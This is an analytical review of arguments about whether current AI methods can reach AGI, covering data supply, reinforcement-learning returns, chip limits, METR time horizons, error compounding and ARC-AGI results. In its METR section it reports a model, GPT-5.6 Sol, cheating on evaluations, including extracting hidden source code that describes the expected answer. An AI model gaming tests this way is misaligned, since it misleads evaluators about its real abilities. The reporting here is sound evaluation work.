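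Altman said more recently that he would bet researchers can still find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the standard design for language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as a concession and contrasts it with Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman's tone has changed, but his bet that a better design exists doesn't imply that the present one can't reach AGI, and a successor to the transformer might still count as a current method.

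Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They also pointed out that you can't tell from a trend line when the trend will end. Their examples were processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s, and airliner speeds, which stopped rising in the 1970s. In both cases manufacturers could have gone faster but no longer found it worthwhile, so these are better examples of a capital constraint than of a technical limit. A critic who argues for a technical limit has to say what will run out.

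### The supply of human text

The supply of text could limit further improvement. According to the refit, each halving of the reducible error takes nearly seven times as much text. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, one halving would take about 100 trillion tokens and two would take about 660 trillion. If developers couldn't find more text and only made their models larger, the data term would stay at its 15-trillion-token value of 0.032, about a fifth of Chinchilla's whole reducible error. These figures are only a rough guide because they extend the formula far beyond the 500 billion tokens of the original experiments.

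In *Will scaling work*, an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic puts the shortage much higher, claiming that developers need 100,000 times more data than they have. The sceptic accepts that better algorithms, images and video, and training on the same text several times would help, but considers these one-off gains that can't keep up with exponential growth.

Other sources of language are smaller than they look. YouTube, for example, has about 150 billion minutes of video, which would yield 30 trillion tokens if people talked throughout at 200 tokens a minute. But most of it is music, still images, game footage and the like, so Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the total is far below 15 trillion, and that removing duplicates and low-quality material would probably cut it by another factor of ten.

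They nevertheless reject the idea that developers will "run out" of data. More is always available at a higher price, for example by paying copyright holders or commissioning experts. Careful filtering also lets developers build equally good models from much smaller datasets. On this account, scarce text makes progress more expensive but doesn't put a fixed limit on it.

Another reply is that models could write their own training data. Narayanan and Kapoor were doubtful in 2024, because developers were using synthetic data mainly to fill particular gaps, such as mathematics or less common languages. They acknowledged one spectacular success, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. It used a lot of computation to choose good moves, trained its network to choose such moves quickly, and then used the improved network to find still better ones. The method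 works because the rules of Go determine who won. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it might carry over to programming but expected such domains to be exceptions.

Developers have since relied heavily on those exceptions, where reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text by producing practice attempts. The limit is then how many attempts developers can afford.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

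The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the improvement costs too much. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One chart varies the compute the model uses to think about each question, and the other varies the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing shows that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

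A hundredfold increase in the computing power used for thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart, which includes the successor model o3, fits this pattern. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

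Ord then compares this with the first stage of training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Other researchers have estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in that training takes about 1,000 times as much thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, six instead of three, so matching one GPT-sized step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

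Ord attributes the poor returns to how little the model learns from each attempt. In the first stage of training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as the first stage.

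Reinforcement learning at first seemed to bring large gains for little extra compute because developers had been doing so little of it. The next table shows how total training compute grows when reinforcement learning starts at 1% of first-stage compute and increases tenfold at each step. Ord estimates that each step brings roughly the same benefit, equal to letting the model think three times as long.

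| Reinforcement learning, relative to first stage | Total training compute | Increase on previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total cost, and the last multiplies it by nine. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the middle row by July 2025, and Ord thought in October that the other leading companies were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from this source. Using a million times Grok 4's training compute would require replacing each chip in its data center with five new data centers of the same size, and would use five years of the world's electricity.

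His evidence is narrow, as he partly acknowledges. It comes mostly from one company's charts of one kind of test, and other developers keep their training curves confidential. A percentage score also can't exceed 100, so the slope of the curve depends on where one measures it.

A more important objection is that Ord measured the methods of 2024 and 2025, and developers have strong reasons to find better ones. For instance, they could score a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, which would give it more to learn from. But if efficiency tripled every year, making up a factor of a million would still take more than 12 years. Developers may also be able to copy AlphaGo Zero by letting a model think for a long time and then training it to reach the same answers quickly. Long thinking would then improve the model itself, whereas Ord treats it as only giving the model more time.

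Even if Ord is right, developers could still improve results by running models for longer on each query. But customers would pay for that every time they used the model, whereas training is a one-off cost.

### Physical limits on chips and memory

Tim Dettmers's December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen" makes an argument that applies to every use of compute. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, where he studies how to run models efficiently. OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* quotes his complaint that most thinking about AGI ignores "the physical reality of computation". According to the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the notes to his debate with the computer scientist Dan Fu, his main points are that progress has diminishing returns, that moving data to and from memory limits how fast chips can work, and that GPUs, the chips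 that run most AI, won't improve meaningfully.

Computers store data in memory and do arithmetic in a separate processor, and moving data between the two takes time and energy. This limit is called the von Neumann bottleneck. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second but can read only 4 trillion bytes a second from memory (round numbers for illustration). To produce one token for one user, it has to read every parameter in the model, and it does about two operations with each. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip does only 8 trillion operations a second and leaves more than 99% of its capacity unused. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, but serving many users at once does, because the chip can use each parameter for all of them before reading the next.

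Fu replied in his own essay, which his employer, Together AI, summarized in *Research POV* (2025). He argues that present systems are nowhere near the limit, because developers waste most of the computing capacity they have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and systems that serve users often use less than 10%. Better software and arithmetic with shorter, four-bit numbers could each recover some of that wasted capacity. Fu also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and the largest new clusters had not yet produced results.

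By Fu's figures, raising utilization from 20% to 100%, which nobody will fully achieve, would multiply training compute by five. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, that would cut the reducible error by roughly 25%. The gain would be useful, but it could happen only once and couldn't make up for chips that have stopped improving. Using fewer bits per number would add something, though that can't continue forever either. Fu has therefore shown that the limit is some way off, which Dettmers could accept without giving up his argument. Together AI sells the kind of efficiency Fu describes, so it has an interest in his being right.

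But Dettmers's argument doesn't establish how much compute AGI would need. Even if chips stopped improving, developers could buy more of them, though each further gain would cost more. Whether rising costs would stop progress before AGI depends on how far away AGI is, which nobody can determine from chip specifications. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts that software, chip design and chip production will all eventually reach a limit, and adds that diminishing returns could slow progress long before then.

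Dettmers himself doesn't think the technology is useless. In the debate he told people to use AI agents or be left behind.

### What the measurements show so far

If any of these ceilings were close, capability should have begun to level off. One way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Models that never took the same tests can therefore be compared, and scores can keep rising after older tests become too easy. The first three scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last comes from its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

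| Model | Released | Index | Points a year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, but Epoch's analysis of the full series also shows no slowdown. With data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later update put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. These results are evidence against predictions that progress would plateau when text ran short in 2024, or when reinforcement learning became expensive in late 2025. They are weaker evidence against Ord's view than they may seem, because he expected gains from longer thinking to continue.

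Progress inside one company may have been faster still. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, discusses a review of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. On an internal version of Epoch's index, Anthropic's pace of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. O'Shei advises caution because METR said the public report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. He also doubts that faster research removes the need for compute, because AI tools can write and debug an experiment in hours, but running it still requires chips.

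The index doesn't show what this progress cost. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues reported in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Yet much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run. Customers who want the best available result may therefore pay more, even as last year's performance gets much cheaper.

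These figures soften Ord's conclusion about long reasoning. Suppose a new ability requires 30 times as much thinking and so costs 30 times as much per question. If prices kept falling at the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, the cost would take between one and a half and just over two years to return to its old level. But part of the fall comes from competition between suppliers, which can't shrink profit margins forever.

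### A test for a technical limit

If AI development hit a technical limit, capability would level off while training compute kept rising. The infeasibility claim would gain strong support if, for two years in a row, Epoch's index gained less than 5 points a year while the compute used to train the leading models at least doubled each year. It would not gain such support if compute were flat too, because developers might simply have stopped increasing their spending. By September 2026 the index had shown no such flattening, which is evidence that current methods have not already reached a limit but does not rule out a later one.

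The main difficulty is measuring compute, the other half of the test, because developers of closed models have largely stopped publishing how much they use, including for their 2026 models. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor were already guessing at model sizes from prices, and Ord had to work from charts without numbers. Totals such as OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts don't show how much compute went into training, because they include the compute that serves customers. If the index did flatten, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether additional training had stopped improving models or developers had stopped adding more of it. To make the test usable, developers would need to publish how much compute each new model used for first-stage training, for reinforcement learning, and per question when it was scored.

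## Whether errors accumulate on long tasks

A system can do well on short test questions and still be unable to finish a month's work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that language models have this problem by design. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose that each step has a probability e of taking the model off course, and that one such step ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then

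**P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ**

If e is 0.001, the model completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. Much of the work people do takes days or weeks, so a system whose success rate fell this quickly would not be an AGI.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that e is constant, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Today's agents clearly do recover from some errors. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, e effectively falls to 0.0001, and the agent completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. At 10,000 steps, its success rate is back to 37%. Checking therefore lets the agent manage tasks ten times longer, but its success rate still falls as tasks get longer. The agent also has to recognize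 its errors, which is much easier when it can run a test than when it has to choose a research question.

Tools can also lower n. A model with a calculator doesn't have to work through a long multiplication digit by digit, so it has fewer chances to make an error.

It is also doubtful that errors are independent. An agent that misreads its instructions may get every later step wrong, while one that reads them correctly may make no mistakes. Suppose runs of 1,000 steps contain one error on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of runs have none. If they come in bursts of ten, there is an average of one burst for every ten runs, and about 90% of runs have none.

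The infeasibility claim depends most on the constant e. If developers halve e every four months, the length of task a system can manage at a given success rate doubles at the same rate. LeCun's formula is therefore compatible with rapid exponential progress. It implies a technical limit only if e has a minimum above zero, and nothing in the formula shows that it does.

### How METR measures long tasks

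METR's time horizons show how success actually falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with results for each new model it tests, sets out the method:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
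2. An AI agent attempts each task, normally six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

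Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows. If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A smaller β flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people timed on these tasks start with little background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel.

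| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

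The first three rows come from results that METR (2026) published in January, using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The last three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. They reflect METR's March 3, 2026 correction to its use of regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to 4.9, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

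METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January results put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The older set of 170 tasks gives 109 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks matters. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon also rose 55% when it changed the tasks.

METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system can't do, but The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. Claude Opus 4.6's interval extends to 66 hours because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the acceleration of early 2026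 was real or a statistical artifact.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon has grown from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours, a factor of nearly 700. If LeCun's formula is right, the error rate per minute of human work, e, must have fallen by about as much in three and a half years. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the 40 hours is a rough figure, but the measurements would have to be wildly wrong for e to have stayed fixed.

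### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord has proposed a model that makes LeCun's reasoning testable on METR's data. It assumes that every minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same risk of failure. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

**P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)**

Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. A better system has a longer h but the same ratio, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. This can be checked against METR's original figures for GPT-5, recorded in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and METR's figures for two later models.

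| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (older tasks) | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older tasks) | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

All three systems fall short of the prediction, which is bad news for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but this doesn't support LeCun's argument. Claude Opus 4.5 has a measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, it would have only a 9% chance of completing a 289-minute task, but the measured figure is 50%. Success falls more slowly as tasks get longer than it would if errors simply compounded.

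This could mean that agents recover from many of their errors, or that some tasks suit them much better than others. For example, a system might fail once an hour on average at half of its tasks, and once every 20 hours at the other half. Its errors would compound on each kind of task exactly according to LeCun's formula. But over all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 2 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, close to GPT-5's actual results. The shortfall therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

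Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64. GPT-5's failures therefore depended much more on which task it faced than on bad luck along the way.

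METR's curve-fitting may account for some of the shortfall. METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve as the 50% horizon, and the slope of that curve depends on results for tasks of every length. If a few short tasks are faulty, or take people longer than METR estimates, a capable system will fail some tasks that look easy, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. Regularization also tends to flatten the curve, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures in the comparison predate the March correction. The logistic shape alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because a logistic curve with the same midpoint and slope as Ord's would put the 80% horizon at 0.37 of the 50% horizon, slightly higher than his 0.32.

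The figures are also very uncertain. On the older tasks, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. At 110 minutes, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27. Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours is a lower bound, so its real shortfall could be larger.

The choice of curve matters even more for work that has to be right nearly every time. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, Ord's model implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. A logistic curve through Claude Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% points implies about 4 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

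### Tidy tests and messy work

Marcus objected to the 50% bar in *The latest AI scaling graph* in 2025. Few employers would want payroll software that worked half the time. He also thought the time a task takes a human was a strange measure of difficulty, since systems that can write complicated programs may fail at things a person does in seconds. METR replies to the first objection that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This defends the trend, but a customer still has to know which half of the work is wrong. A system that succeeds half the time can save a lot of labor if checking its work takes a few minutes, but very little if checking takes as long as doing the job.

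Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself had already listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. Software can score every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. That last difference bears directly on LeCun's argument. An agent can rerun a failed test, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to restore a deleted database, so METR's tasks may make recovering from mistakes look easier than it is in an office.

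OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains, but the success rates are still far below what one would expect from systems that can supposedly complete a week's work. Results also varied widely by the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

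The same data gives another rough check on whether errors compound. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, a constant failure rate predicts they will complete about 21% of tasks that take six. OpenAI's figure for the longer tasks was 35%. This is weak evidence, because the two groups contain different tasks and researchers choose what to delegate, but it agrees with METR's results.

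At 80% success the gap between tests and real work is much wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam calculates horizons of about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

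Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. The METR figures he uses are also extrapolated from scores on Epoch's index. An 80% horizon of a few minutes depends heavily on how often agents fail at very short tasks, where errors have little time to accumulate. His comparison is a good reason to distrust METR's horizons as forecasts of what AI can do in a workplace, but it is much weaker evidence that compounding errors cause the gap.

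Even on tidy tasks, cheating can make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the resulting estimates of the 50% horizon:

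- 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, which is its usual rule
- 71 hours if it discards those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, which included competing to train a small language model quickly and rating a set of philosophical arguments.

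### A plateau in reliable work

LeCun's argument would gain support if the rate of uncaught errors stopped falling. The clearest sign would be a lasting plateau in the 80% horizon on new, messier tasks. The 50% horizon is less useful because it can keep growing as systems learn more kinds of task, even if they remain unreliable at each. The tasks have to be new because developers may have trained their models on problems like the old ones.

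A reasonable threshold would be growth of less than 50% in this horizon over two years. As with Epoch's index, the threshold would apply only if training compute kept at least doubling each year, because Whitfill and colleagues expect slower compute growth to delay high-reliability horizons the most.

The 80% horizon on METR's software tasks has not plateaued. It rose from about 37 seconds for GPT-4 to just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a roughly 300-fold increase. Naam finds that the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had predicted. It still grew, though, and four months is too short to establish a plateau.

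The evidence on judgment is thinner. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of METR's new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, according to Faisal, a year after rating every model "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and it would have to time people on many more and run each system on them repeatedly before anyone could tell a plateau from noise.

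## Whether current systems can learn what their training did not cover

AI agents have improved fastest at programming and mathematics, where developers have plenty of data and a computer can check the answers. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI, argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. People are less restricted. A new employee has to learn procedures that exist only inside the firm, and a lawyer may have to apply a statute that is a week old. Current methods can't produce AGI unless they can produce a system that learns such things on the job.

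### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, which makes this kind of learning central. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This is stricter than requiring a system to match people at their work, because a system could do that after learning very inefficiently.

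The forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (first published in November 2025 as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence") uses DeepMind's AlphaStar as an example of inefficient learning. AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That is more than 2,500 times the essay's generous estimate of a human professional's practice, about 23 years, which assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth to age 35. Some leading players also suspect that opponents who met AlphaStar repeatedly learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar couldn't adapt to them. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

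Driving gives a similar contrast. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its author had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice.

These comparisons leave out what the human learner starts with. A teenager has spent years seeing, moving and judging distances, with a brain that evolution shaped for those tasks. The first stage of a language model's training might play a similar role. If so, the fair measure is how much experience an already trained model needs to learn its next skill. AlphaStar had no general training to draw on, so its 60,000 years are poor evidence of how much such a model would need.

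### Fixed weights and the context window

The weights, or parameters, of today's language models stay fixed after release. A model can still learn within its context window, which is all the text and images it can take into account at once. If someone invented a card game and gave the model the rules and a few sample hands, it could play competently. The rules affect every later calculation in that conversation, but they don't change the weights, so a new conversation starts without them.

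Software can save the model's notes and load them next time. Critics deny that this amounts to continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release without a new training run, partly because space is limited. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. If every cell takes one token, a context window of a million tokens holds 244 screens. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports 144 successful playthroughs by people thinking aloud, averaging about 950 actions each. At one screen per action, a full record of an average playthrough would need almost four such windows, so the system has to leave most of it out.

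Notes also hold only what somebody can put into words. An experienced editor often knows a paragraph is wrong before they can explain why, and may never be able to write a rule that a beginner could use. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that a model with fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but can't form truly new concepts. He compares a language model to a net that still has holes however densely you weave it.

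Notes could still work. A large, well-organized set can hold more than any person remembers, and thousands of copies of a model can read it at once. Developers can also train the next version on what the last one did. This isn't continual learning, but customers who get a better model every few months may not mind. Cao's case for new concepts is also hard to assess. His company says its system suggested a butterfly-wing structure for a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet. But a writer at Transformer got a similar design from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades.

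### Learning by acting

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks intelligence comes from experience. Text records what people have learned, so a system that imitates it acquires their conclusions without learning from the consequences of its own actions. In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto described an algorithm called temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction using the next one. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 40% a move later. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 58% without waiting to see who wins. A system that learns this way can keep improving as long as it keeps acting.

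David Silver, Sutton's former student, raised more than $1 billion for a company that aims to reach superintelligence this way, without imitating human data. The best precedent for his approach is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system he worked on that beat a leading chess program without studying human games. But as with AlphaGo Zero, the rules of the game determine who won. In an office, people may not know for months whether a decision was good, and they may never know which action led to the result.

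Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a good world model, an internal model of how the world works that predicts the result of each possible action. An agent with one could try out plans in simulation before acting. LeCun's proposed design compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts the summary rather than details such as individual pixels. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a version of this design from Meta, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

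In a chapter of its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that an agent can't learn to act by passively reading text or watching video, because it needs to test what causes what. But the chapter also says a body isn't strictly necessary for this, and finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level agents.

The evidence on whether language models already form world models is mixed. Transformer describes a small model that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet represented the board in its internal activity. Another team trained models to give almost flawless driving directions in New York City, but found that the models' internal map was full of impossible routes. If critics are right about the importance of acting, today's models should do badly in an unfamiliar world whose rules they have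 to discover. ARC Prize built its latest test around such worlds.

### What the ARC tests involve

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that every enclosed area becomes yellow. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules. A typical puzzle took people about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. More than 400 untrained people helped test that every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solvable.

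In May 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 3%. Late that year, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90%, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC Prize doubts that general ability accounts for all of this. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, even an unseen puzzle will resemble something from training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the colors ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. The model had probably trained on ARC data, though this doesn't show that Google was deliberately targeting the test.

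ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of colored cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also aimed to keep random play from beating a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.

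The designers tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two completed every level on their first encounter. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score compares the number of actions the AI takes on a level, a, with the number a median successful player took, h:

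**level score = (h/a)²**

If the person took 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system gets slight extra credit for beating the human figure, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason between them for as long as its budget allows. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, but it doesn't measure how much computation the system uses.

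ARC Prize seems to have made the human baseline easier to match after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the baseline as the second-best of ten players, whereas the April version of the paper uses the median successful player. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in the first report and 0.50% in the April paper.

### How memory changed the scores

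A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move, except for any notes it writes. A provider's harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarizes older material when the context window fills up.

The table gives scores on both. The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

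| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

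OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with preserved reasoning and compaction. The model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, nearly five times the official 7.8%. OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

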